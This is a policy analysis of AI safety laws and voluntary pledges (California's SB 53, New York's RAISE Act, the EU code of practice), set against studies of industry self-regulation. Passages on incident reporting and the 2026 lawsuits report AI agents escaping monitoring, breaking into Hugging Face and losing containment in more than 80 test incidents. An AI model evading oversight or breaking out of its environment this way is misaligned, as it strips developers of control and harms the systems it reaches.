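California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. *SB 53* (2025) notes in its opening findings that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported enough, or consistently enough. New York followed with the RAISE Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act is binding, and developers can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply with it. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models.

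| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish | Publish, follow and review every year | Publish and follow | Give to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary if needed to reduce risk |
| Report on each new model | Publish, with no deadline | Publish by the day of release | Publish risk documents | Give to the AI Office, normally by release |
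| Serious incidents | Work towards sharing information | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Stopping if risks are too high | Promised | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Enforcer | None | State attorney general | State attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through the AI Office |
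| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |
| In force | Signed May 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

The American laws made most of the documentation promised in Seoul mandatory but left out the most demanding promise, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't control. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators and reviews its safeguards before releasing a model. It does not have to reach any particular decision, but it can be fined for failing to follow its own framework. A company that writes a firm condition for halting into that framework therefore makes the condition enforceable.

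SB 53 is stricter than the Seoul commitments about timing and honesty. Publishing a first model card late, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now break California law if the model were large enough to be covered. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Most reportable events involve death, injury or damage on a very large scale. One category covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and catastrophic risk materially increases. It is therefore doubtful whether OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

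The European rules carry much larger penalties. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Since 2 August the Commission has also been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

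### Who signed the European code

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that they do so, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. These incentives to sign, which the Seoul commitments did not offer, also make signing weaker evidence of goodwill.

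According to Kroet (2025), 26 companies were among the first to sign. The list kept by the European Commission shows how the twenty Seoul signatories responded:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code.
- xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out transparency and copyright.
- Meta refused.
- The other ten, including Nvidia, Samsung and the three Chinese signatories, are not on the list.

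Some of those ten may have had no reason to sign, because they did not sell a large general-purpose model in Europe, but Meta clearly had one. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta had accepted the Seoul text, including the promise to stop, a year earlier. The two documents differ in many ways, which limits the comparison, but Meta objected to the one that a regulator would use to judge it.

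xAI's partial signature did not excuse it from the rest of the law. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that decline to sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get. xAI therefore has to satisfy the Commission on transparency and copyright in some other way.

### Whether the laws reached companies that had not published

No company that ignored its Seoul promise to publish a framework is known to have published one when a law required it. If one had, that would suggest that legal force mattered more than signing. But the laws are a poor test, because they mostly apply to companies that had already published frameworks.

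California requires a developer to publish a framework only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. New York adopted the same revenue threshold. Smaller companies such as Inflection, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu probably earned too little to meet it. IBM and Samsung earn far more than $500 million but are not known to have trained a model above California's computing threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the most obvious companies for these laws to cover, and all five had published frameworks before California's law took effect.

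Mistral is a better test because it signed the European code and some of its models are probably large enough to fall under the safety chapter. The EU's duties began in August 2025, but Mistral still had no published framework the following June, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index. Enforcement began two months later, though Mistral can comply by giving its framework to the AI Office without publishing it. So the law may have led Mistral to write a framework that outsiders can't see, but Mistral still hasn't kept the promise it made in Seoul to publish one.

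The laws also make it harder to tell whether companies publish because of their pledges. Leading developers were releasing model cards on launch day by the end of 2025, before SB 53 applied. The California law has required them to do so since January 2026, so prompt model cards from covered companies in 2026 are weak evidence that the White House or Seoul pledges had an effect. A pledge could still explain disclosures that go beyond what the law requires.

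### How a public promise can become deceptive

The second route does not need a new AI law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under a law that long predates AI. Under a policy the agency issued in 1983, it decides whether a practice is deceptive in three steps:

1. It identifies what the company told customers. This may be an explicit claim, an implied one, or an impression created by leaving out something important.
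2. It asks whether this is likely to mislead customers who interpret it reasonably. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.
3. It asks whether the claim is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what customers buy or do.

Suppose an AI company tells business customers that independent experts test every model before release, and then releases one that no outside expert has tested. The claim is specific and false, and a bank choosing between models might well rely on it. A promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks would be much harder to challenge, because it is unclear what would make it false.

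Joint pledges don't fit this test well. They are usually addressed to governments or the public, so a company can argue that nobody bought its product because of a pledge signed in Seoul. That argument is weaker if the company repeats the pledge to its own customers. OpenAI reprinted the White House commitments on its website, which makes them look more like OpenAI's own claims.

A company takes a greater legal risk if it quietly stops doing what its website still promises than if it announces the change before acting on it. After an announcement, customers can't easily claim that the company misled them about its current practice. Anthropic announced the change first when it dropped its promise to pause.

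The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order that tells the company what to do, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook paid no fine when it accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises. In 2019, after a second investigation, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

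### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

When Trump announced the White House accord on 29 September, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball pointed out that he left out the FTC. Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed.

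The FTC's demands ran to more than 50 pages for each company. They covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency wanted to compare what the companies had told customers with what they had done. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic had warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and lead to changes in the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

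A subpoena is only a demand for evidence. By early December, the FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking a joint pledge or of anything else.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law in its heading, but not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it was ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. As the attorney general introduces it, the case therefore rests on OpenAI's own assurances and rules rather than on anything the company signed with competitors.

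One of the most damaging allegations in California's lawsuit is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the Hugging Face hack (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

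California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the total depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. If each misled customer counted, the total could be enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which could matter more than the fines.

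Other states' suits against OpenAI also focus on the assurances it gave users about its own product, ChatGPT. Florida sued in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation under several laws, including its law against deceptive trade practices (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). A group of state attorneys general followed in October.

Statements that promise nothing can create legal risk too. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking a court order to change their conduct. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes their leaders' warnings about AI as evidence that they knew the danger. It includes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". A plaintiff could also use the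 2023 statement on extinction, which several of these leaders signed, to argue that a later harm was foreseeable.

### Whether pledges lead to laws or hold them off

Supporters of pledges argue that when companies try out a practice, legislators see that it is feasible and then require it of everyone by law. California's findings, which cite the companies' voluntary frameworks, fit this account.

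However, the Seoul pledge can't have given California the idea. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols. Newsom vetoed it that September. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the law Newsom signed a year after the veto. The early company frameworks may have influenced both bills, but they were individual policies rather than joint statements.

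The companies' lobbying supports the view that they make promises partly to avoid laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 after signing the White House and Seoul pledges. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That request is unusually direct evidence because OpenAI was proposing to substitute a voluntary commitment for a state law.

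California's SB 53 is more limited. It lets companies follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's rules only for reporting incidents, and only if the state approves the standard. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, so the industry's response was not uniform. The official legislative analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature).

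Amendments weakened New York's law before it took effect. They cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Hochul had objected that the original bill's duties were broad and lacked detail, and the changes brought it closer to California's law. Meanwhile, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had chosen the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. This shows that some people in the industry opposed the bill, but not that the fund caused the amendments.

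The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws directly. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to challenge any that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). The September 2026 accord could be used to argue that companies already regulate themselves. But Congress was deadlocked anyway, so it is hard to show that the accord prevented a federal law.

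Voluntary pledges seem to have influenced what AI laws contain more than whether they passed. The earlier pledges did not stop California, New York or the EU from legislating, and California's legislators treated the gaps in voluntary reporting as a reason to act. But the American bills that became law mostly require what leading companies had already agreed to do, while stricter proposals failed or were narrowed. The pledges may not be why, because Governors Newsom and Hochul had their own reasons to avoid driving away a large industry.

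### Whether legal risk makes companies promise less

SB 53 gives companies a reason to word their frameworks cautiously. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that outsiders will test every model for four weeks, and another writes that it "may use" outside testers where appropriate. If both have a model tested for only two weeks, only the first has broken its framework, and it could owe up to $1 million. The law requires both to describe their use of outside evaluators but lets them decide how firmly to commit. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

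Some developers have shown signs of such caution. Meta rejected the European code, and xAI accepted only one of its three chapters. The signatories of the White House accord listed controls that they "should implement". Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

The timing of Anthropic's change is suggestive, but the company gave other reasons for it. It had published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the older policy as a voluntary document. Separating the two may reduce the legal risk of making ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies. Outsiders also have to check which document contains a promise before they can tell whether it is legally enforceable.

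SB 53 was in force and the FTC was already investigating when Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators much greater access. A fine of $1 million would hardly deter the largest developers. Lawsuits over deception could cost them more, but they also give companies a reason to avoid precise public assurances. Researchers could check whether this is happening by comparing the same companies' frameworks from before and after January 2026 and counting how often "will" became "may".

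## What studies of pledges in other industries found

AI pledges are hard to study because they have few signatories, there are only a few years of data, and almost no similar companies declined to sign. In other industries, hundreds or thousands of companies have decided whether to sign a pledge, and public records of their pollution, accidents or legal violations often cover the years before they signed. Four cases are especially useful: a safety programme for chemical companies, a statement by American chief executives, a set of United Nations principles and a climate alliance of banks.

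### What a comparison with non-signers removes

Suppose some chemical companies pledge to reduce their pollution. The table gives the average toxic emissions of a plant, in tonnes a year.

| | Five years before signing | Year of signing | Five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed | 140 | 120 | 90 |
| Companies that did not | 90 | 80 | 70 |

Signers cut their pollution by 30 tonnes and the other companies cut theirs by 10, so the estimated effect of the pledge is a cut of 20 tonnes. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between the groups, such as larger plants, and anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new law. Looking only at the last column could make the pledge seem to have failed, because signers still pollute more, while looking only at signers could credit it with the full 30 tonnes.

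The method does not correct for signers and non-signers already being on different trends. In the five years before they signed, signers were already cutting emissions by 10 tonnes more than the others. If that gap had continued without the pledge, the pledge would explain only 10 tonnes. The method therefore accounts well for two of the four explanations for follow-through, old habits and causes that affect everyone, but poorly for companies that sign because they are about to change. It also understates the effect of a pledge that influences companies that did not sign.

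### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and in 1989 its main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its codes contain more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. A board member of the association called the programme's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

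King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Federal law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year, and they used these reports to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and type of production. The program had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members were larger and better known than other companies, and polluted more than others in the same line of business. A company with a poor record may have had the most to gain from joining, because membership made it look like everyone else.

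Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period, but King and Lenox found no sign that joining the programme helped. After 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. When King and Lenox measured emissions relative to similar plants, members again improved more slowly, although that gap was no longer statistically clear once they allowed for lasting differences between companies. They suggested that the programme might have drawn critics' attention to non-members, which could have reduced pollution among companies that never joined.

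Later researchers tried harder to separate the effect of joining the programme from the reasons for joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, reported that members cut their toxic air pollution per employee by 11.8% a year during the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members. The difference disappears when members are compared with plants that were equally likely to improve.

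Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) made that comparison by using the fact that a company usually joins Responsible Care with all its plants at once. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, so Dow's plant in Louisiana may become a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. The published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, applied this to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, about as much as the industry normally cuts in four years. The method assumes that Dow does not use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, and the estimate is less reliable if it does.

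### Fewer accidents, and little gain from certification

The same programme seems to have made plants safer. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated that it prevented 0.66. The first estimate is more than four times the second, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

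The difference between accidents and pollution most likely arises because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) similarly suggest that companies follow safety rules out of self-interest. They found no significant reduction in accidents between 1995 and 2010, so the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or non-members may have caught up.

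Critics had long complained that nobody checked what members did. In 1992, a campaign group phoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

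From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an outside auditor and renew it every three years, as many critics had wanted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants. Neither study found a statistically significant average effect. One possible reason is that the auditors certified management systems rather than results, and a company with excellent procedures for setting and reviewing targets can still choose easy ones.

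### The chief executives' promise to all stakeholders

On 19 August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. Its 181 signers committed to serving customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Their promises included paying employees fairly and protecting the environment, but the signers set no targets or deadlines.

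*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined more than 600 documents from 128 public companies whose chief executives had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. Within two years, 105 of these companies had updated their governance guidelines, which set out whom the board should serve. Only nine changed the wording on the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. Twenty-six companies received shareholder proposals asking how they would implement the statement. All of them opposed the proposals, and none accepted that signing required it to change anything.

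This is good evidence that the signers' companies did not think the statement committed them to new policies. It is weaker evidence about their conduct, because a company can treat its workers better without rewriting its guidelines. Bebchuk and Tallarita also had no comparison group, so they could not show whether signers changed more or less than other companies.

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 signers of the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose with 3,961 other public companies, giving more weight to those that resembled the signers in size, profits and other respects. On the study's main measure, signers were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have broken federal rules and received a penalty of more than $5,000 in 2018 or 2020. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 for environmental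 ones, and it did not narrow significantly after the signing. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, but adding data from 2017 and 2021 gave the same result.

Two studies of narrower outcomes had different results. El Ghoul, Guedhami and Jamshed (2025), in *Redefining Purpose*, found that signers avoided more tax than other companies and did not significantly change their behaviour after 2019. Glambosky (2023), in *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation*, found that signers spent less on buying back their own shares, relative to similar companies. This change was in the direction the statement implied, although the pandemic led many large companies, including banks, to suspend buybacks a few months after the statement.

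*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) is the main dissenting study. It found that signers had higher ratings than non-signers for their treatment of workers, communities and the environment in both 2019 and 2021. Signers' ratings for workers and communities also improved more, though the result for workers was fragile. After Russia invaded Ukraine, signers were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to leave Russia, controlling for size and industry but not for how much business a company had in Russia.

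Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signers had better ratings, but they argue that companies get better ratings mostly by publishing more about themselves. A company's communications staff would find it harder to improve its record of violations. Dammann and Lawrence also make a different claim, that a signature helps investors identify companies with certain values. This could be true even if signing changed nothing, because companies that already hold those values may be more likely to sign.

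### Cheap steps and costly ones

The United Nations launched its Global Compact in 2000. Companies that join endorse principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. They must report on their progress, and the UN has expelled thousands for failing to do so. But it does not verify the reports, so a company with a good record that files nothing is more likely to be expelled than one that files a poor report on time.

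The political scientists Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash compared members and non-members of the UN Global Compact among almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010, using ratings of their conduct on human rights and the environment. Members did better than non-members on superficial measures but worse on more fundamental and costly ones. The ratings have some of the same weaknesses as those in the Business Roundtable studies, but a bias in favour of companies that publish a lot should have helped members on both kinds of measure, so it probably doesn't explain why they did worse on one.

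The threat of expulsion evidently did not solve the problem. Members could be expelled for not reporting, which gave them a reason to report, but reporting was easier than the other things they had promised to do.

### The banks that promised to reach net zero

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is the closest of the four cases to the Seoul commitments on AI. Forty-three banks founded it in April 2021 with United Nations support, and membership later approached 150. Each bank promised to bring the emissions it financed to net zero by 2050, to set targets for 2030 within 18 months of joining, and to report every year. The banks set most of their own targets, as AI developers do under the Seoul commitments.

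The economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez used official records of bank lending in 19 European countries to compare members with banks that had made no such commitment. Both groups changed their lending and interest rates for high-emission industries by similar amounts, and the researchers could rule out an extra cut in lending by members of more than 2.6%. Members' borrowers were also no more likely to set climate targets of their own, which suggests that members had not persuaded them to become cleaner.

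Marcin Kacperczyk and José-Luis Peydró found slightly more favourable results when they studied banks that had joined a different scheme for setting emissions targets. After joining, these banks lent less to high-emission companies, but the companies' environmental performance did not improve.

The alliance's members voted to close it in October 2025. American state attorneys general had been investigating several members since 2022, partly on antitrust grounds. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, the six largest American banks left within about a month. The remaining members loosened the alliance's requirements in April 2025, and large European banks left that summer. The American banks all faced the same political pressure, so they might have left at about the same time even if none had cared what the others did. Their exit may therefore not have been the collapse of a stag hunt,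 in which each bank leaves because it expects others to leave. If membership had not changed their lending, they also gave up very little by leaving.

### A voluntary programme that did better

The usual example of success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American electricity companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit each nuclear plant about every two years and grade it. The chief executives then see one another's grades at a private meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

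A regulator also backed the institute. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The table compares the institute with the other programmes.

| Programme | Who checked members | What a bad record could lead to | Number of members | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
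| Nuclear institute | Its own expert inspectors | Higher premiums, referral to the regulator | A few dozen | Safer plants |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Members themselves, later other companies | Expulsion in theory | About 130 to 160 | Fewer accidents, no less pollution |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | Loss of certification | Not comparable | No clear further gain |
| Business Roundtable statement | Nobody | Bad publicity | 181 at first | No fall in violations |
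| Global Compact | Nobody verified reports | Expulsion, but only for not reporting | Thousands | Gains on superficial measures |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Mostly members themselves | Loss of membership | Nearly 150 | No change in lending |

This comparison supports the advice of Andrew King, who carried out the early study of Responsible Care. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, evaluate compliance impartially, and have a way to make new rules as circumstances change.

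However, the evidence for the nuclear institute is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and each company had seen that an accident could ruin a plant's owner. The institute may deserve much of the credit, but researchers can't separate its effect from these other influences.

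Some statistical evidence suggests that inspection helps. In their survey of earlier research, Li and colleagues cite two studies in which plants certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved their performance. They also describe programmes without inspections that had no measurable effect, including one for ski resorts. But researchers disagree even about the effect of a well-known government programme of the 1990s that asked companies to voluntarily reduce 17 toxic chemicals. Certification in Responsible Care also had disappointing results, so audits are not always enough.

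### How far the findings apply to AI developers

The statistical methods used in these studies are poorly suited to AI developers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in industries with only a few companies, nearly all of them tend to join at once, which makes the effect of joining hard to identify. A small group also provides little evidence. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, while Microsoft and Amazon did not. Suppose outside experts rank all eight by how much their safety testing improves over the next year, and the two non-signers come last. If signing made no difference and every order were equally likely, this would happen one time in 28, or 3.6%. If just one signer ranked below just one non-signer, the chance of a result at least that favourable to the accord would be 7.1%, above the 5% that researchers usually accept. Because companies choose whether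 to sign, even a ranking with both non-signers last would not show that the accord caused the difference.

AI researchers also lack a good measure of the outcome. The chemical studies were possible because the law made thousands of plants report on the same substances every year, whether or not their owners had joined a pledge. The audit of the White House AI commitments had to rely on what companies chose to publish. Even if reporting were mandatory, it would be hard to use the same test every year, because a test that is difficult for one year's models may be too easy for the next year's.

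The findings about incentives are more likely to apply to AI. Chemical companies seem to have kept the part of their promise that protected their own plants, and members of the Global Compact took the steps that cost them least. AI developers that pledge both to protect their models from theft and to delay risky releases could likewise keep only the security promise. Their average score across the two promises would hide the failure to delay releases, which matters most to everyone else.

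Public alarm is another common feature. Jennifer Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people regard as unsafe or untrustworthy. The same alarm may push companies to improve with or without a code, as the Hugging Face break-in did at OpenAI. Companies can also respond by working on their reputation instead. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish reduce their own catch, while chemical companies that pollute suffer mainly if the public notices. A trade association can therefore help its members by improving public opinion of them, even if they pollute as much as before.

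An AI pledge may be easier to enforce because so few companies are involved, though their small number also makes its effect harder to measure. Half a dozen developers can watch one another closely, and each is large enough to lose a great deal if an accident discredits the industry. The nuclear companies had the same advantage, but they competed much less. An AI developer that stops to fix a model may lose customers to a rival, which did not usually happen to a utility that shut a reactor for repairs. The proposed AI standards authority would resemble the nuclear institute in its small membership and technical expertise, but unless the plans change, it would have no regulator to call on when a member ignored its findings.
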